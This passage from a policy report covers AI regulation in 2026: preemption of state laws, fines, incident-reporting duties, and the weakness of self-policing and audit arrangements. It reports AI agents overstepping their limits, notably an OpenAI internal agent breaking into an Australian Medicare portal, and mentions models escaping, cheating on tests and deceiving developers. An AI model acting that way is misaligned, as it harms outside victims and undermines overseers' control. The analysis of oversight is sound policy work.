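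An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still binds developers. To block it, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with an existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. There is hardly any federal law on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The trade argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). Companies might do better by arguing that the state is forcing them to speak, since much of SB 53 requires them to publish information.

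Only Congress can settle the matter, and it had not done so by the elections of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their victory makes a ban on state laws unlikely if no federal rules replace them. States could still give up their frontier rules in return for a federal law with real powers. Opinion does not divide entirely by party, as Republican governors such as Florida's Ron DeSantis have defended the states' right to legislate.

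The companies' complaint about 50 sets of rules is weaker for frontier safety than for most uses of AI. New York deliberately copied most of California's text, and a developer that complies with the EU's code already does nearly everything that both states require. State laws on hiring or insurance software, by contrast, differ in substance. If Congress overrode the state laws on frontier safety without replacing them, no American statute would require a frontier developer to have a safety plan.

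### What one developer could pay

The table shows the maximum fines for a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover that breaks each of these laws once. That turnover is about €55 million a day, or €634 a second. The conversions use rates of $1.15 and 1,700 won to the euro.

| Law | Maximum | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | €600 million | 11 days |
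| RAISE Act, later violation | €2.6 million | 69 minutes |
| SB 53 | €870,000 | 23 minutes |
| AI Basic Act | €17,600 | 28 seconds |

The EU's maximum is about 690 times California's and 34,000 times South Korea's. California counts each violation separately, so repeated breaches could cost a company much more, but prosecutors would have to prove hundreds of them to reach the EU's figure. The gap would be narrower for a small company. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% of turnover would be only €3 million, so the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would apply.

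The EU can impose higher fines for banned practices. It could fine the same developer 7% of turnover, or €1.4 billion, for a system that manipulates people in a prohibited way.

The maximum fine is a poor guide to what companies will pay. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and a first fine for a late document would be far below €600 million. For a large developer, an order to withdraw a model may be a greater threat than a fine. If this developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it would lose about €11 million for each day it sold nothing there, and after 55 days the loss would exceed the largest fine.

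A small penalty can still deter a developer if the publicity would hurt its business. A court's finding that a developer lied about a dangerous model could drive away customers, and a company preparing to sell shares would have to disclose the finding to investors. But a fine that a company earns back in half a minute does not deter one that has already decided to ignore the ministry.

### Too heavy or too weak

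Critics say these laws slow European and American companies while Chinese competitors catch up. The complaint is strongest for small firms with high-risk products. They have few lawyers and can't be sure what compliance involves until the technical standards are published. EU legislators largely accepted this when they postponed the dates.

The argument is much less convincing for frontier developers. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros when legislators chose that threshold, so few start-ups reach it. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Producing the required documents costs a few salaries at companies that spend billions on computing. Uncertainty is probably the larger burden. A developer that doesn't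 know whether Article 55 covers its internal tests can't tell how much of its research it has to explain to EU regulators.

Others complain that officials barely enforce the laws. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier that year, 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph notes. In November 2026, Pour Demain signed an open letter to EU leaders with two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

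Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to use its powers. The American car regulator, with half a century of experience, had spent almost 22 months examining Tesla's cameras without reaching a decision. Opening formal proceedings against two of the largest developers within six months of the Office getting its powers would be quick by the Commission's standards.

The letter's other point, that the EU should be able to verify what developers declare about themselves, is harder to answer. The Act's most demanding duties depend on these declarations, such as how much computing a developer used and how its models scored. The law now allows the EU to check them, including by giving it access to a model's weights, but every evaluation will need people who can run a frontier model and recognise when it is cheating on a test. With 36 such people, the Office can read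 every developer's safety report but repeat the tests in only a few.

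## Receiving incident reports and responding to emergencies

The European Commission could ask about the escapes of summer 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them. No government watches AI agents as they work, so officials depend on developers or victims to notice problems and report them.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system. The hospital or the developer has to detect the break-in and report it to an authority. Officials then triage the report by judging how serious the break-in is, whether it is continuing and who else is exposed. Someone has to order the developer to stop the agent, or the hospital to disconnect its system. Finally, someone should publish an account so that other hospitals can fix the same weakness.

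Triage is harder when nobody can tell why an AI agent acted as it did. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its incident response framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It warns that operators who can't see how far the damage extends may shut down far more than necessary.

| | Receives reports | Leads the response | Can order a developer to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office for the largest models, national authorities for high-risk systems | Member states' cyber and emergency services | The Commission and national authorities |
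| United States | State offices by law; CISA mostly by choice | CISA helps victims and the FBI investigates | Nobody in general, though Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and sector regulators | The Cabinet Office, with the NCSC | Nobody, for a frontier model |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration | The same agency, with the police and ministries | The Cyberspace Administration |
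| Australia | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | The National Cyber Security Coordinator | Nobody, under any AI law |

Telling the public what happened in an incident is the step for which governments most often have no formal process. Australia has a Cyber Incident Review Board that can publish no-blame reviews of serious cases. The United States had a similar board until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Elsewhere the public usually has to rely on what the developer or a minister chooses to disclose.

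### Legal duties to report

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | The same harms; the code of practice also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Much the same as California |
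| Deadline once the company knows | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | None required | None required | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office |
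| Reports filed so far | None due in practice before December 2027 | No public count | No public count | None; the duty starts on 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines all start when the company learns of an incident, so New York's, which looks the strictest, can still produce a later report than California's. A developer that discovers an incident after 54 days and takes New York's full 72 hours to report it files on day 57, six weeks later than one that notices at once and takes California's full 15 days. The deadlines don't help much unless developers also monitor their agents.

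California's definition would also exclude most of what happened in 2026. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as the FRONTIER Act's, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt, so an agent could break into a dozen companies and copy their files without triggering a report. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it applies only if the model deceived its own developer.

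Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory has to follow its first report of an incident with an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. But in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the reports had not given it a full count.

Keeping reports confidential makes companies more willing to be frank and stops working attack methods from spreading, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The laws in the table require only the formal report. Regulators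 can publish incident data, as the US car regulator does for the crashes that companies must report to it for cars with automated driving.

### American guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a broader definition in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes a control incident as one where an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so ordinary misuse falls outside the definition. NSA (2026) gives examples such as an agent moving sensitive data to a system where it doesn't belong.

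The guidance's ten practices run from preparation to reporting, and several address failures that contributed to what happened in the British institute's July test. Developers should tell agents which actions are off limits, restrict their network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and build a way to cut them off quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. After an incident, developers should contact the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

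The agencies' recommendations are voluntary. By the time they were published, Google, Meta and others had admitted to escapes like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. An office that received that many reports would need a common severity scale to find the urgent ones, but the agencies ask each company to set its own severity scores and leave further work on scoring for later.

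The government also has to settle who does what. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded a May 2026 workshop of more than 400 people that the 2025 AI Action Plan called for making AI part of existing incident response, with NIST in the lead. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), sent out in November, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

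A separate federal duty would apply to victims. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA expected to finish the rule implementing the law by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but in November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). If an AI agent broke into a power company, the rule would require the power company to report it, but generally not the agent's developer, which has the records of what the agent did.

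### Britain's October measures

On 12 October 2026, British ministers proposed adding protection against loss of control over AI, and a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would require providers of essential services to give first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

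It isn't clear how firm the plan for these changes is. Muncaster reports that Narayan, the AI minister, presented them as planned amendments, but the Cabinet Office said in its press release only that it would "explore" them and work out the details with Parliament and technical experts. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that success would depend on which organisations the duty covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". Baker also wanted developers to monitor agents as they run, so that incidents don't surface months later.

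The NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the digital department will jointly plan how to contain an incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office fears such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads a wider programme against cyberattacks. None of them gained the power to make a developer switch off a model. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta asked for kill switches to be considered as part of the bill.

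### Emergency planning in China

China put AI into its general emergency planning earlier than most countries. In February 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national emergency response plan that names AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives provincial officials a reason to prepare for an AI emergency without waiting for a special law. But the plan covers emergencies of every kind and gives little detail on how officials would respond to an out-of-control model.

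China's rules on cybersecurity incidents are more concrete. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a relatively serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than European and American deadlines for reporting AI incidents. But they too apply mainly to the organisation whose network is hit, and they don't require anyone to notify a foreign victim of a Chinese model.

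### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most AI incidents that cyber agencies handle are attacks by people using AI. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not a new type of attack, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

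The agencies divide the work much as they do for other cyberattacks. CISA and the NCSC warn potential victims, help those already hit and pass on technical details of the attack. The FBI investigates the attackers and can seize their servers with a warrant. None of these steps requires proof that AI was involved, so the agencies could respond immediately with their existing powers.

Institutions that receive incident reports are limited because the developer often holds the best evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. A less careful company could have banned the accounts and told nobody. California's law would not have required a report, since nobody was physically hurt.

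### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In September 2026 CNN and others reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government system. Documents tabled in parliament and OpenAI's own account identify the system as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about health spending run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme. Holmes, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, instead places the breach at the health department.

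OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to study medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an OpenAI email saying that the agent then found a way to make the Medicare server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Early reports mentioned four hacked websites, but the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had used the other three normally, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

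| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
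| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Services Australia had not noticed it in 12 weeks. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in and about 29 days after its security team had recorded the incident. The government then took another nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office, bringing the total to 92 days.

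*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and for writing to a general mailbox. In fairness to the company, Services Australia set up that address for tip-offs about security flaws. But OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one more tip about a possible flaw. A phone call to the Australian Cyber Security Centre would probably have reached the right people the same day. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered lawmakers' questions on 6 October, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

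Australia had no AI law that required OpenAI to report the incident. Its privacy law requires organisations to disclose serious leaks of personal information, but OpenAI had found no sign of one. The duty would have fallen on Services Australia anyway. Australian criminal law bans unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to conduct abroad. However, prosecutors must show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is difficult if the researchers only asked for a study of medical spending. The government sought advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police.

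Laws elsewhere might not have done better. California's reporting duty would hardly have applied, because nobody was injured. The EU's code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have meant mid-August. But OpenAI could have replied that the breach of statistical files did not count as serious harm, or that the Act exempts research on unreleased models.

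Services Australia could repair its own portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic work. But no Australian official had the power under AI law to make OpenAI change its tests, keep its logs or hand them over. Albanese complained to Sam Altman directly, and the company supplied technical information voluntarily. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

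### Private systems, foreign victims and public weights

The Australian breach came to light because it had an outside victim, whom OpenAI eventually told. If an agent had sabotaged safety research on OpenAI's own servers, only the company might have known. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But these assessments are the company's own judgements about future risk, and the summaries need not describe every incident. The American guidance fully covers internal incidents, but it is voluntary.

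A developer with victims in ten countries has to work out whom to tell in each. The authority that can compel the developer is usually in the developer's own country, while the people with the strongest reason to complain are in other countries. TechSpot mentions talks between the United States and China on warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Even if those talks succeed, a warning system between the two countries would not have helped the Australian government. A published list of national contacts who can be reached day and night would be cheap and would not need a treaty.

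Models with public weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them, and the developer has no logs of what users do with their copies and no accounts to ban. A victim may never learn which model an attacker used, so few of these attacks would be reported under a duty to report AI incidents. Officials can still protect hospitals and ministries, whichever model an attacker has downloaded, by getting weaknesses in their systems fixed sooner. Muncaster reports Narayan as saying that Britain's central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

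## Leaving checks to developers and the auditors they hire

Developers have the logs and the unreleased models, and they employ most of the people who understand them. A government can therefore set an aim, such as preventing models from breaking into other people's computers, and leave the companies to check whether their models meet it. The United States relies mainly on this arrangement for frontier models. The arrangement began in July 2023, when seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts.

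### The Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were separate from the texts that governments signed. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below them promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

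The companies did better than the governments, which never produced the thresholds they had hoped to have ready for Paris. By the end of 2025, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had counted 12 companies with a published framework. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one that METR recognised. Some frameworks were also late. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished it in August.

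In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of the model's safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no institution had the job of deciding who was right.

The promise to stop has been the least durable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened it, which they could do because they had written the rules themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt training if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that one company's halt would help little while competitors carried on.

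### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Musk signed for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, and its first commitment covers such behaviour. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments, and Stan lists the dates that the companies agreed with the president's task force on 3 December. The table combines these commitments and dates.

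| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
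| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its text does say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines for the UK's voluntary pledges binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

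The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, but set no date for the first new version. The board review isn't a firm commitment, since the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold it.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. Its board committee may then meet by the end of January with only the internal team's account to read.

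### What an audit needs

Investors rely on an audit of a listed company's accounts because the auditor compares them with accounting rules that the company did not write. Under the accord, each company designs the controls its auditor will report on. Suppose one company requires a person to approve every agent's access to the internet, while another only logs that access. Both could pass an audit that checked only whether the controls worked as intended. The companies could solve this by adopting a common standard, such as the federal guidance on control incidents published in October, but they have not promised to.

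The auditor also needs access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an outside test of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on whether the company monitors every use. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit, but the escapes of 2026 support its argument.

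The accord does not specify a level of access, and companies have already interpreted it differently. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and said this met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer.

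An auditor that can't survive losing a client will hesitate to report bad news about it. EU law treats a financial auditor's independence as something that may be at risk if one large client pays more than 15% of its fees for three years in a row. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no other work, would get about 17% of its fees from each, or half from each if it audited only two. A firm can avoid this dependence by having many other clients or, like METR, by relying on donations and taking no payment from developers for its evaluations.

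Evaluators can be tied to the companies they assess by business interests and social relationships as well as fees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture, one of the evaluators it names, is a consulting firm large enough to afford losing Anthropic as a client. But it has also had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. METR has no such business, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

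Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore comply by having its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the accord does omit these rules.

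The accord provides for reports to the board but not to the public. Anthropic has gone further by letting METR's six evaluators publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (Begeek, 2026) mentions limited exceptions for sensitive information. The right to publish partly addresses Gyges's criticism, because Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled METR after an unfavorable report. It would be a more convincing safeguard if someone other than Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive.

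Finally, a bad audit must have consequences. A listed American company that cannot file audited accounts may be removed from its stock exchange. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to ensure that problems get fixed, but its power depends on the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who push too hard for fixes.

Existing law could impose some consequences. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, although Duball notes that Trump did not include it when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors could sue if it misled them about its audits. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. These remedies are all slow, and most would require outsiders to learn what the auditor had found.

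### Who checks the auditors

Financial auditing was largely self-regulated in the United States until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

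The board's inspectors still found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Financial audit firms have a century of practice, detailed standards and an inspector who can fine them. AI auditors have none of these, and nobody publishes a comparable failure rate for them.

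AI companies may create their own overseer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body that the industry pays for, but the comparison makes the companies' plan look stronger than it is. The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, FINRA can expel members from the business, and a federal agency supervises it.

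### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A company's own staff often tell outside evaluators where to look. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Associated Press that there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

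The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that his job was to talk to METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company has good reason to control who hears about unreleased models and security weaknesses, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover conversations with a private evaluator. A written agreement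 between developer and evaluator could list what staff may discuss and bar the developer from punishing them for it.

### What developers have offered on their own

Some companies have gone beyond the accord. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

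Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back while doing little for everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' training continue during the delay. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

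OpenAI's proposal, also from 30 November, would cover several companies. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that their proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of eight is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely words.

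Perplexity is easy to measure, but it can miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but objected that developers could easily game the measure. They could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make the model more capable without changing its perplexity. Under the proposal, someone must also decide whether safeguards are adequate. If the companies decide together, an agreement to hold back their products might conflict with competition law.

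In early December, developers signed another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse finds it unclear whether the ten principles bind anyone.

### How far to trust self-policing

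Speed is the best argument for leaving the work to companies. The six signatories needed just over two months to agree on deadlines, while most of Europe's standards for the AI Act are still unfinished. Companies also know their systems best. Trump told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open.

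Supporters also point out that companies can't capture a regulator that doesn't exist. This is not very reassuring, because the usual fear about capture is that companies will end up writing their own rules, and under the accord they already do. The argument works better as a warning about replacing the accord with an agency that depends on the largest developers for its expertise, since that agency could write rules that only those developers could afford to follow.

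*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's response to the embedded evaluators partly supports this account. Altman promised to match Anthropic within days, but OpenAI delivered something weaker.

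Competition also discourages developers from slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists rivalry at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team of the kind the accord calls for could have raised the same warnings and had them dismissed too, unless it had the power to stop a test or go straight to the board.

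Even a well-meaning company has a conflict of interest, because outsiders bear most of the damage from a bad release. Lawsuits can shift some of that cost back to the company. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but insufficient, and Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to it. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages is weakest as a deterrent against the worst disasters.

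Several developers are asking for more than the accord. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to companies' own checks and outside assessments. Such a law would keep a developer from gaining an advantage by skipping tests its rivals had paid for.

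## Dividing the work between countries

The law Amodei has proposed would bind developers in the United States, but the government portal that OpenAI's agent broke into was in Australia. Someone who steals a model's weights can run them in any country that has enough chips. Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies to deal with such problems.

| Job | Body | Who takes part | Notable absentees | Does it bind governments? |
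|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | International AI Safety Report | Experts from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | The United States did not back the 2026 edition | No |
| Assess the science | UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | None by region, but the United States voted against it | No |
| Agree on test methods | Network of testing institutes | Founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States | China | No |
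| Discuss policy | UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member | None | No |
| Collect companies' reports | G7 Hiroshima Process, with the OECD | The G7 and supporting countries | China | No |
| Make law | Council of Europe convention | Most of Europe, and some states elsewhere | China, India, Russia | Only states that ratify, once five have done so |
| Spread the benefits of AI | World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 37 others | The United States, all EU states, India, Japan | It has issued no safety rules |
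| Warn of incidents | US-China dialogue | Two governments | Everyone else | No |

### Two panels of scientists

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Governments nominate experts who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. Bengio told Time magazine that the United States had declined to back the second edition, although it had supported the first.

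The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. No more than two of its members may share a nationality. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel may study only civilian AI, and its job is to describe the evidence without prescribing policy.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, warns mainly that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

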